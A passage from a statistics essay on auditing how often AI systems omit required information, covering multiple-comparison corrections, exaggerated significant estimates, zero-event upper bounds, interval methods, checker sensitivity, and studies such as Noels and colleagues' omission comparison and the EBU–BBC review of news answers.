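The Bonferroni correction is valid however correlated the tests are, but it is stricter than necessary when they overlap heavily. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* analysed each dataset in 48 ways, using simulated medical data with no real effect. At least one analysis was significant in 70% to 76% of the datasets, compared with the 91% expected from 48 independent tests. The minP method, which estimates how small the lowest of the 48 p-values would be by chance, kept this rate at 5%, and Bonferroni kept it below 5%.

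Such methods need enough data to estimate the correlation. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that a similar method did better only once samples reached about 200 observations. For confidence intervals with fewer than 100 observations, it recommends the Šidák correction, which is nearly the same as Bonferroni (for 12 tests, the significance threshold for each is 0.00427 instead of 0.00417).

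### Why significant results from weak audits exaggerate

A weak audit can detect a small difference only when chance makes it look large. Suppose a system omits adverse items 2 points more often than favourable ones, and the standard error of the difference is also 2 points. The result is significant only if the estimate is at least 3.9 points in either direction, which happens 17% of the time. The significant estimates average about 5 points in size, two and a half times the true gap. If the audit had an 80% chance of detecting the gap, they would exaggerate it by only about 12% on average.

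Correcting for many tests makes this worse for the findings that are still significant. With a Bonferroni correction for 12 tests, an estimate has to reach 5.7 points to be significant, and the estimates that do average about 6.5 points.

*Published estimates of group differences in multisensory integration are inflated*, a study of experiments on perception, calls this selection the "statistical significance filter". In its simulations, 300 participants gave 23% power to detect a 5-point difference between groups. At that power, significant results would overstate the difference about twofold on average. *Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry* drew small samples from a large set of brain recordings to measure the problem. With samples of 30, power was about 10%, and 98.6% of the significant features had effects more than five times as large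 as in the full data. The study measured effects as shares of variance, so a fivefold effect corresponds to a difference between groups roughly 2.2 times as large.

Small topics have the largest standard errors, so an auditor who ranks 50 topics by omission rate will tend to find the smallest ones at both the top and the bottom of the list.

### Repeated looks at incoming data

Testing the results after each batch of answers, and stopping once they are significant, raises the risk of a false positive. *Statistical Gems and Cautions*, advice from a dental journal's statistical board, lists such interim analyses among the practices that increase this risk. If an auditor tests at the 5% level after each batch, the overall risk is about 14% with five equal batches and about 19% with ten. Stopping at the first significant result also exaggerates the estimated difference, since the audit ends when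 the difference happens to look large.

The simplest remedy is to fix the sample size and test once. An auditor who needs the option to stop early can fix the number of looks in advance and use a stricter limit at each. For five equally spaced looks, a limit of about 0.016 keeps the overall risk at 5%.

### A study with thousands of omission rates

Noels and colleagues compared 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia, using agreement among at least 80% of the models as their standard for omissions. They asked each model to "Tell me about" each of 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. This produced 156,486 responses, which works out to one per figure for each of 66 combinations of model and language.

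Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, checked the descriptions against three sets of norms: 17 UN development goals, 28 human rights and 14 international crimes. For each norm, it judged whether the description said the person had advanced the norm, harmed it, both or neither. Noels and colleagues call a statement that someone advanced a norm praise, and a statement that someone harmed one an accusation. For crimes, praise means saying that the person fought the crime, and an accusation means saying that the person committed it. An omission was counted when a model left out praise or an accusation that met the 80% standard. The published rate is the share of people with at least one such omission, among people with at least one agreed item.

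The models agreed on at least one crime for 310 figures born in "other developed countries". In English, GPT-4o left out an agreed crime for 9% of them. Omission rates varied widely for figures born in China. Claude, Wenxiaoyan and YandexGPT tended to have higher rates than the other models, but they also wrote the shortest answers, averaging about 1,000 to 1,150 tokens, compared with 1,700 to 2,900 for the others. Noels and colleagues did not control for length. The rates also exclude refusals, so a model that refuses to discuss the most sensitive figures can have a low omission rate.

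The results fill 18 charts, one for each language and set of norms. The chart for development goals in Spanish has 9 models, 7 regions of birth and separate rates for praise and accusations, or 126 rates. Readers of that chart can make 504 comparisons between two models on the same region and 378 between two regions for the same model, or 882 in total. If there were no real differences, about 44 of these would be significant at the 5% level by chance. If all 18 charts were this size, there would be 2,268 rates, nearly 16,000 comparisons and about 800 such false findings.

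Noels and colleagues report no significance tests, confidence intervals or corrections for multiple comparisons, though they warn that the samples are small and the results "not clear cut". Readers who pick out the highest rates are therefore judging the differences by eye.

The Spanish chart shows how much a correction for multiple comparisons would matter. Claude omitted agreed praise for 26% of 50 figures born in China and 12% of 793 born in other developed countries. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.008, which looks convincing for a single planned comparison but is far above the Bonferroni limit of about 0.00006 for 882 comparisons. The data on accusations are weaker still. Only 19 figures born in China had an agreed accusation, so a rate of 5.3% means one figure, and an observed rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 15%.

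Another difference would remain significant after any of these corrections. LLaMA-3.2 omitted an agreed accusation for 34.9% of 459 figures born in other developed countries, compared with 8.5% for DeepSeek, a difference nearly ten times its standard error. LLaMA-3.2 also had high rates for every region. The cause could be moderation or simply poor Spanish, and the rates alone don't distinguish between the two.

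### What a consensus standard does to the comparisons

When models are judged against each other's answers, their omission rates are no longer independent. If nine models all give valid descriptions, an item needs eight mentions to reach 80%, so at most one model can omit any agreed item. If two models leave an item out, it drops off the list and is not counted as an omission for either.

This makes models' answers look more complete than they are and hides differences between panels. Suppose nine models each independently omit 10% of the items that belong in an answer. The measured omission rate would be 5.6%. If they each omitted 20%, the measured rate would rise only to 7.7%.

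A bad model also improves the results of the others, because when it omits an item, a second model can omit the same item without penalty. Replacing one model can change the rates of all the rest, even if their answers stay the same. Related models, such as the two versions of LLaMA in this panel, may leave out the same items. A correction for multiple comparisons can't fix any of this, because it adjusts only for chance, and here the standard itself depends on the models' answers.

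Auditors could improve the estimates by building a separate list for each model from the answers of the other eight. If the models omit items independently, this would recover the true rates of 10% and 20%. It would still miss items that most models omit, so a list from outside the panel is better. Noels and colleagues already used Wikipedia to check that each description was about the right person. Auditors could also use such a source to draw up the list, though it would have gaps too.

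### Ways to make fewer comparisons

An auditor can name one primary comparison before collecting data and test it at the full 5% level. The example with rates of 15% and 10% then needs 683 items of each kind instead of 1,620. The auditor can still publish the other comparisons, labelled as exploratory. *Statistical Gems and Cautions* similarly recommends that clinical trials have only one primary outcome.

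One overall test can check whether omission differs between topics at all, before any topic is tested separately. Mandujano Reyes applied this approach to six models that answered the same 1,497 questions and found a difference between the models (p = 0.0005). The evidence was much weaker when the test did not account for the models having answered the same questions (p = 0.013). Of the 15 pairs of models, 5 differed significantly without a correction and 3 after a Bonferroni or Holm correction. One of those three was borderline, because its p-value was just above the limit under another reasonable statistical model (0.0034 against 0.0033). A significant overall test does not show which topics or models differ, so the later tests still need a correction.

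Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012), in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, argue that corrections only widen the interval around an extreme estimate, while partial pooling in a multilevel model moves the estimate itself towards the others. In their data on a programme for premature infants, the effect was significant at seven of eight sites without a correction, six with Benjamini–Hochberg and five with Bonferroni. Their model estimates all eight effects together, which reduces exaggeration but can hide a real outlier.

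The auditor can also screen all 400 comparisons without a correction, then test the five most important leads on new queries. The correction then covers 5 tests instead of 400, which reduces the sample per test from about 2.8 to 1.5 times what a single test would need. The new estimates also aren't exaggerated by the selection of leads. But the auditor should not use the first-stage estimates to choose the second-stage sample size. If a true gap of 2 points first appeared as 5, a follow-up with 80% power to detect 5 points would have only about a 20% chance of detecting the true gap.

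### The case against correcting at all

Some researchers reject these corrections. Rothman (1990), an epidemiologist, points out that a test of a true null hypothesis has a 5% chance of error "whether one or one billion are examined". In *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, he argues that corrections assume that chance is the first explanation for everything, and that they make researchers miss real effects. *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* adds that the meaning of a result shouldn't depend on how many other tests the researcher ran. Under Bonferroni, the same finding about one medicine could be significant in an audit of five medicines but not in an audit of 20. Both papers recommend that researchers report their tests openly and let readers judge.

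The same article objects that the Bonferroni correction tests only whether all the null hypotheses are true together, which rarely interests anyone. Frane replies that this is true of a single overall test, but the Bonferroni correction supports a separate conclusion about each hypothesis, even when some of the others are false.

Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, accept informal judgement when a study asks one focused question through a few related tests and reports them all equally. They consider informal judgement misleading for large exploratory searches, where nobody can judge the role of chance by intuition. But they also criticise the routine use of Bonferroni, because it makes sense only if real effects are rare and false findings do everyone far more harm than missed ones. Gelman (2014),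 in *In one of life’s horrible ironies*, noted that he now spent "lots of time worrying about multiple comparisons", partly because of a paper arguing that they can cause problems even when researchers chose their hypothesis in advance and did not search the data for results.

Rothman's argument holds for an audit that publishes all 400 estimates with their intervals without singling any out. It fails once the auditor headlines the largest gap, because the 5% error rate applies to a comparison chosen in advance, not to the most extreme of 400. The right correction then depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. An auditor who plans to accuse a company of suppressing adverse evidence should control the family-wise error rate. One looking for missing drug warnings to investigate can use Benjamini–Hochberg, or no correction at all, since a false lead does little harm and a missed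 warning could injure a patient.

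## What is the smallest omission rate a realistic budget can detect?

The smallest detectable omission rate depends on what the auditor means by detection. An auditor may want to see at least one omission, to put an upper limit on the rate after finding none, to show that the rate exceeds a tolerance, or to estimate the rate itself. The table shows how many answers each goal requires at rates of around 1%, when each answer is checked for one required item. The last column allows for the invented audit's design effect of 3.

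| Goal | Example | Independent answers | Answers with a design effect of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| See at least one omission | 95% chance, if the true rate is 1% | 299 | about 900 |
| Bound the rate after finding none | Upper bound below 1% | 299 | about 900 |
| Show that a tolerance is exceeded | True rate 2%, tolerance 1%, 80% power | 793 | about 2,380 |
| Estimate the rate | 1%, give or take half a point | 1,522 | about 4,560 |

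### Seeing at least one omission

If a system omits an item from a share p of its answers, the chance that n independent answers contain no omission is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditor sets this equal to 0.05 and solves for n:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If the omission rate is 1%, an auditor needs 299 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one omission, since ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) is 298.1. A rate of 0.1% requires 2,995 answers, and a rate of 0.01% requires 29,956.

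This goal requires the fewest answers, but it supports only the weakest claim, that omissions occur. An auditor who finds one omission in 299 answers knows very little about how common omissions are, because the exact 95% interval for the omission rate runs from less than 0.01% to about 1.8%.

### The upper bound after finding none

Now suppose the auditor finds no omissions in n answers. The upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time, as for the DeepSeek-R1 topic groups with no cases. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, written for early trials of new treatments, gives the derivation. The auditor solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p instead of n, so the exact upper bound is

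p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so the equation becomes np = 2.996 and the bound is about 3/n, known as the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients. With 30 patients, the rule gives 10% and the exact bound is 9.5%.

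| Answers, none with an omission | Upper bound, independent answers | Upper bound, design effect of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 8.6% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.89% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.090% |

These are one-sided 95% bounds. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval uses 0.025 instead of 0.05, which gives about 3.7/n.

An auditor certifying a system this way should also work out how often a good system would fail. A system with a true omission rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of producing 299 answers with no omissions. Even a system with a rate of 0.1% would fail about a quarter of the time. Allowing one omission in 473 answers also keeps the upper bound below 1%, and it raises the 0.1% system's pass rate from 74% to 92%. But the auditor has to choose this rule beforehand, because extending a planned audit of 299 answers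 to 473 after finding one omission gives a bad system a second chance to pass.

Upper bounds can also mislead when reused in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. For example, if an auditor finds no omissions in 100 answers on each of ten equally important classes of medicine, each class has an upper bound of 2.95%, and so does the average of the ten bounds. But pooling the 1,000 answers gives a bound of 0.30% for the average omission rate.

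The same paper warns about comparisons that mix methods. If one system has no omissions in 100 answers and another has 10 in 1,000, a buyer might compare the first system's upper bound of 2.95% with the second's observed rate of 1%, which would make the first look about three times worse even though it has no known omissions.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) recommends using what the analyst already knows about the likely rate. Without such knowledge, the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. If all 100 sampled answers include the item, a Bayesian analysis that treats all omission rates as equally likely beforehand gives an average estimate of 0.98%. The Jeffreys prior, another common starting assumption, gives 0.50%. If an earlier version of the system omitted the item in 3 of 300 answers, the auditor could add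 those answers to the 100 and estimate 3 in 400, or 0.75%. This is reasonable only if the update did not change how the system handles the item.

### How little a clean result says about rare omissions

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates how often a test would find nothing even though the system has a fault. The paper is about harmful answers, but the arithmetic is the same for omissions.

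| True rate | No cases in 250 answers | In 520 | In 2,100 | In 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

The same paper calculates how much a clean result should change an auditor's estimate. Suppose an auditor thinks a system's omission rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.05%. A clean result in 520 answers is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower, so the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 43%. If the two possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, the same result lowers the probability of the higher rate to 7%.

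An auditor deciding between omission rates of 1% and 0.5% needs 458 clean answers to shift the odds tenfold towards the lower rate. Deciding between 0.1% and 0.05% takes 4,602, and between 0.01% and 0.005% takes 46,049. The largest of the eight test sets in the paper has 2,100 questions. An omission audit of that size could provide useful evidence about an item missing from 1% of answers, but almost none about one missing from 0.01%.

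### Why dividing by the design effect is only approximate

The bounds for a design effect of 3 come from dividing the number of answers by 3 and using the formula for independent answers. But the design effect describes only the variance, and the chance of finding no omissions also depends on how the omissions are spread over the queries.

Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 answers, five to each of 200 unrelated queries, and finds no omissions. If the correlation between answers to the same query is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4(0.5) = 3. The table gives the upper bound on the omission rate under several assumptions.

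| Assumption | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 answers are independent | 0.30% |
| Correlation of 0.5, with rates that vary smoothly between queries (beta-binomial model) | 0.65% |
| Correlation of 0.5, with a few queries that omit the item about half the time and others that never do | 0.77% |
| Correlation of 0.5, dividing by the design effect | 0.89% |
| Each query always omits the item or never does (correlation of 1) | 1.5% |

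Dividing by the design effect gives a somewhat cautious bound here. Using the wrong correlation would distort the bound more, and the auditor can't estimate the right one from a clean audit, because every query has an observed omission rate of zero. The correlation has to come from a pilot or an earlier audit. Without one, the safest choice is to count each query once and report the 1.5% bound.

Exact intervals also assume a whole number of independent yes-or-no results, and an effective sample size such as 333.3 answers is not a whole number. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* therefore recommends publishing the exact interval for the actual counts and a second one from a model of the clustering, such as the beta-binomial.

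*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* describes how to calculate such an interval. The analyst draws many candidate pairs of values, each with an overall rate and a number for the spread of individual clusters' rates around it. The analyst then weights each pair by how well it predicts the count in every cluster, and takes the middle 95% of the weighted overall rates. In simulated tests of up to 100 questions, only this method's intervals contained the true rate as often as they should at every sample size. Intervals based on cluster-robust standard errors contained it too rarely. After an audit that finds no omissions, though, the interval depends strongly on the candidate values for the spread, so the auditor should publish those too.

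An exact interval is enough if every answer is to a different, unrelated query. If queries have several answers or share topics, the auditor needs the beta-binomial model or something similar.

### Intervals for a handful of omissions

The simple confidence interval is also unreliable when an audit finds only a few omissions. This is what different methods give for 2 omissions in 100 independent answers:

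| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Simple formula | −0.7% to 4.7% |
| Wilson | 0.55% to 7.0% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 0.62% to 7.0% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0.24% to 7.0% |

The simple formula gives an interval that includes impossible negative rates and has a much lower upper limit than the other intervals. The *Wilson interval* contains every rate that a standard test would not reject, where the test calculates the standard error from the rate being tested instead of from the estimate. The *exact interval* uses binomial probabilities directly.

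*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* compared these methods on simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions. At 100 questions, the simple 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson and Bayesian intervals and describes the exact interval as wider than necessary.

That advice suits ordinary test scores better than rare omissions. The simulation drew true rates evenly from 0% to 100%, so only about one in a hundred was below 1%. If a system's true omission rate is 0.17%, a sample of 100 answers contains at least one omission about 16% of the time. In those samples, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals lie entirely above 0.17%. They therefore contain the true rate only 84% of the time, compared with 99% for the exact interval. The exact interval is the better choice for an auditor who plans to report a low but non-zero omission rate, even though it is wider.

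### Showing that a rate exceeds a tolerance

If the tolerated rate is t and the true rate is p, a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power takes approximately

n = (1.645 × √(t(1 − t)) + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − t)²

independent answers. The auditor uses 1.645 instead of 1.96 because only an excess counts as a failure. With a tolerance of 1% and a true rate of 2%, the top of the fraction is (0.1637 + 0.1178)², or 0.0792, and the bottom is 0.0001. That gives 793 answers.

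| True rate, with a tolerance of 1% | Independent answers | Answers with a design effect of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 2,830 | about 8,490 |
| 2% | 793 | about 2,380 |
| 3% | 236 | about 710 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of answers needed because omissions come in whole numbers. With 793 answers, a system exactly at the 1% tolerance would show 13 or more omissions about 6% of the time and 14 or more about 3%. The auditor therefore has to set the limit at 14, which reduces the power to about 72%. Restoring it to 80% takes about 850 answers.

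Proving that a system's omission rate exceeds its tolerance takes more data than seeing one omission, because some omissions are expected even from a system within its tolerance. With 299 answers, an auditor would have a 99.8% chance of seeing at least one omission if the system's rate were 2%, and a 95% chance if it were 1%. Seeing an omission would therefore not distinguish between the two rates.

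Estimating the omission rate takes the most data. For a 95% interval of plus or minus h, the auditor needs about 1.96² × p(1 − p)/h² independent answers, where p is the omission rate. If the rate is 1%, the auditor needs 1,522 answers for a margin of half a percentage point and about 6,085 for a quarter of a point.

### When the checker misses most omissions

All these numbers assume a perfect checker. Fox and colleagues' fact-by-fact pipeline flagged 24.6% of clinical notes with a planted omission and 2.7% of complete ones. If 1% of answers have an omission, the pipeline would correctly flag 0.246% of all answers. An auditor would then need about 1,216 answers, instead of 299, for a 95% chance of at least one correct flag.

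The auditor also has to find that correct flag among the false ones. In 1,000 answers at a 1% omission rate, 10 have an omission and the pipeline catches 2 or 3 of them. It also flags about 27 of the 990 complete answers, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. The cheaper single prompt, with 36.9% sensitivity and a 6.2% false alarm rate, needs about 810 answers for the same chance of at least one correct flag. It produces about 61 false flags per 1,000 answers, so about one flag in eighteen is correct.

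Low sensitivity also weakens clean results. If reviewers examine all the pipeline's flags from 1,000 independent answers and confirm none, the upper bound on the omission rate is 0.30%/0.246, or 1.2%. With a design effect of 3, the bound is about 3.6%.

This calculation assumes that the pipeline has the same chance of catching every omission, but in practice it misses some kinds far more often than others. Fox and colleagues report that neither method can handle omissions when the missing fact is still fully restated elsewhere in the note. If an auditor counts such cases as omissions, checking more answers with the same method will not find them.

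### The EBU–BBC study of news answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest human reviews of AI answers, and it gives an idea of what a large budget can achieve. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, conducted the study with the BBC. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news.

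The study used 30 core questions, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" and "Who is the Pope?" Each broadcaster put every question to all four assistants and asked them to use its own reporting where possible. The study covered 14 languages. The Finnish broadcaster Yle took part in two of them, which made 23 sets of answers and a maximum of 30 × 4 × 23 = 2,760 answers. Refusals, technical failures and absences reduced this to 2,709, which 271 journalists reviewed. They also reviewed 353 answers to questions that individual broadcasters had added, for a total of 3,062.

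The journalists rated each answer for accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialising, and context. The context criterion is the closest to an omission check, because the journalists judged whether a non-expert would get enough background and enough of the relevant perspectives to understand the answer. They could report no issues, some issues or significant issues, or say that they didn't know.

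| Assistant | Answers | Significant context issues | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 675 | 157 | 23.3% |
| Gemini | 675 | 85 | 12.6% |
| ChatGPT | 678 | 68 | 10.0% |
| Perplexity | 681 | 66 | 9.7% |
| All | 2,709 | 376 | 13.9% |

Some of these omissions made a true statement misleading. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. The source had investigated only 29 of the 219 in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29. Copilot cited a Czech radio debate between two opposing views but mentioned only one.

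The 13.9% covers more than omissions, however. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) lists three ways to get context wrong: leaving out an important detail, leaving out an important viewpoint, and including irrelevant information. The journalists also had no reference list, so each decided what an answer should have contained. The result also depends heavily on the threshold, since counting the further 31% of answers with "some" context issues would raise it to about 45%.

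The broadcasters' project teams checked whether the evidence supported each significant issue. This removes false alarms, but EBU describes no similar search for issues the journalists missed.

For conclusions about news questions in general, the number of core questions (30) matters more than the number of answers (2,709). Each core question has about 90 answers, and some questions were much harder than others. Excluding sourcing issues, the share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 9% for how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup to 48% for whether Trump was starting a trade war. The shares EBU gives for the six highest and six lowest questions imply a correlation of roughly 0.03 to 0.07 between answers to the same question.

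If the correlation for context issues is 0.05, the design effect is about 5.5, and the 2,709 answers give about as much information as 500 independent ones. The interval for the overall rate then widens from 12.6–15.2% to about 11–17%. Even the wider interval is too narrow if journalists at the same broadcaster judged context in similar ways. The study also chose its questions from popular searches that most of the broadcasters had covered, so they aren't a random sample of news questions.

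The comparison between assistants is more reliable because all four answered the same questions. Copilot's rate is about twice the others', and the Swedish broadcaster SVT suggested that this is because Copilot gives shorter answers. The study is much less able to detect rare problems. If the assistants omitted something important on only 2% of news questions, there would be a 55% chance that the study's 30 questions included none of those.

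### What three budgets can detect

Journalists in the EBU study reported that thoroughly checking a single long answer could take "multiple hours." If every answer took two hours, reviewing all 3,062 would take about 6,100 hours, or more than three years of full-time work for one person.

Expert reference material can cost even more. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* cites CUAD, a collection of 510 contracts that law students labelled and experienced lawyers reviewed, at an estimated cost of $2 million, or about $3,900 per contract. At this price, the 299 documents needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one omission when the omission rate is 1% would cost about $1.2 million.

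The next table assumes two hours of review per answer, a perfect reviewer, one required item per answer and queries chosen at random. It leaves out the time for writing reference lists. Each cell gives the result for independent answers, then for a design effect of 3.

| Review time | Answers | Lowest rate with a 95% chance of seeing one omission | Lowest rate that the audit can show to exceed a 1% tolerance (80% power) | Margin of error if the rate is 10% |
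|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 hours | 100 | 3.0%; 8.6% | 5.4%; about 9% | 5.9 points; 10.2 points |
| 2,000 hours | 1,000 | 0.30%; 0.89% | 1.9%; about 3.1% | 1.9 points; 3.2 points |
| 6,000 hours | 3,000 | 0.10%; 0.30% | 1.5%; about 1.9% | 1.1 points; 1.9 points |

Ten times the budget reduces the lowest omission rate an auditor can detect tenfold, but the margin of error only about threefold. With 200 hours, an auditor can catch a common omission but can learn little about whether a system meets a 1% tolerance. With 2,000 hours, the auditor can show that a system omits the item at two or three times the tolerated rate. Even 6,000 hours would often be too few to show that a true rate of 1.2% exceeds the tolerance. Comparing adverse with favourable items needs a separate calculation, because the auditor has to detect a difference between two rates.

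The design effect matters most for the smallest budget. At the invented audit's 25 answers per topic, 100 answers would cover only four topics. If the budget covers the reference lists, an auditor with 200 hours should instead collect one answer to each of 100 unrelated queries, so that the results for independent answers apply.

A machine checker can make the budget go further if the auditor only needs to find at least one omission. Suppose the pipeline screens the answers and a person spends 30 minutes on each flag, which is quicker than a full review because the flag names the missing fact. In 200 hours, the reviewer could examine 400 flags, about as many as 14,000 answers would produce. Screening those answers at $0.45 each would cost about $6,300. Even with the pipeline's low sensitivity, the auditor would have a 95% chance of catching at least one real omission if the omission rate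 were about 0.09%, or 0.26% with a design effect of 3. Reading 100 answers in full would give the same chance only if the rate were at least 3%.

But only about 3 of those 400 flags would be correct at the 0.09% rate. If the reviewer accepted 1% of the false flags, that would add 4 false omissions to the 3 real ones. This is a serious risk, because the clinicians who checked the scribe census accepted 45 of the 46 candidate errors they saw. A second reviewer who doesn't know the first reviewer's decisions should therefore examine every accepted flag, mixed with some items known to be false.
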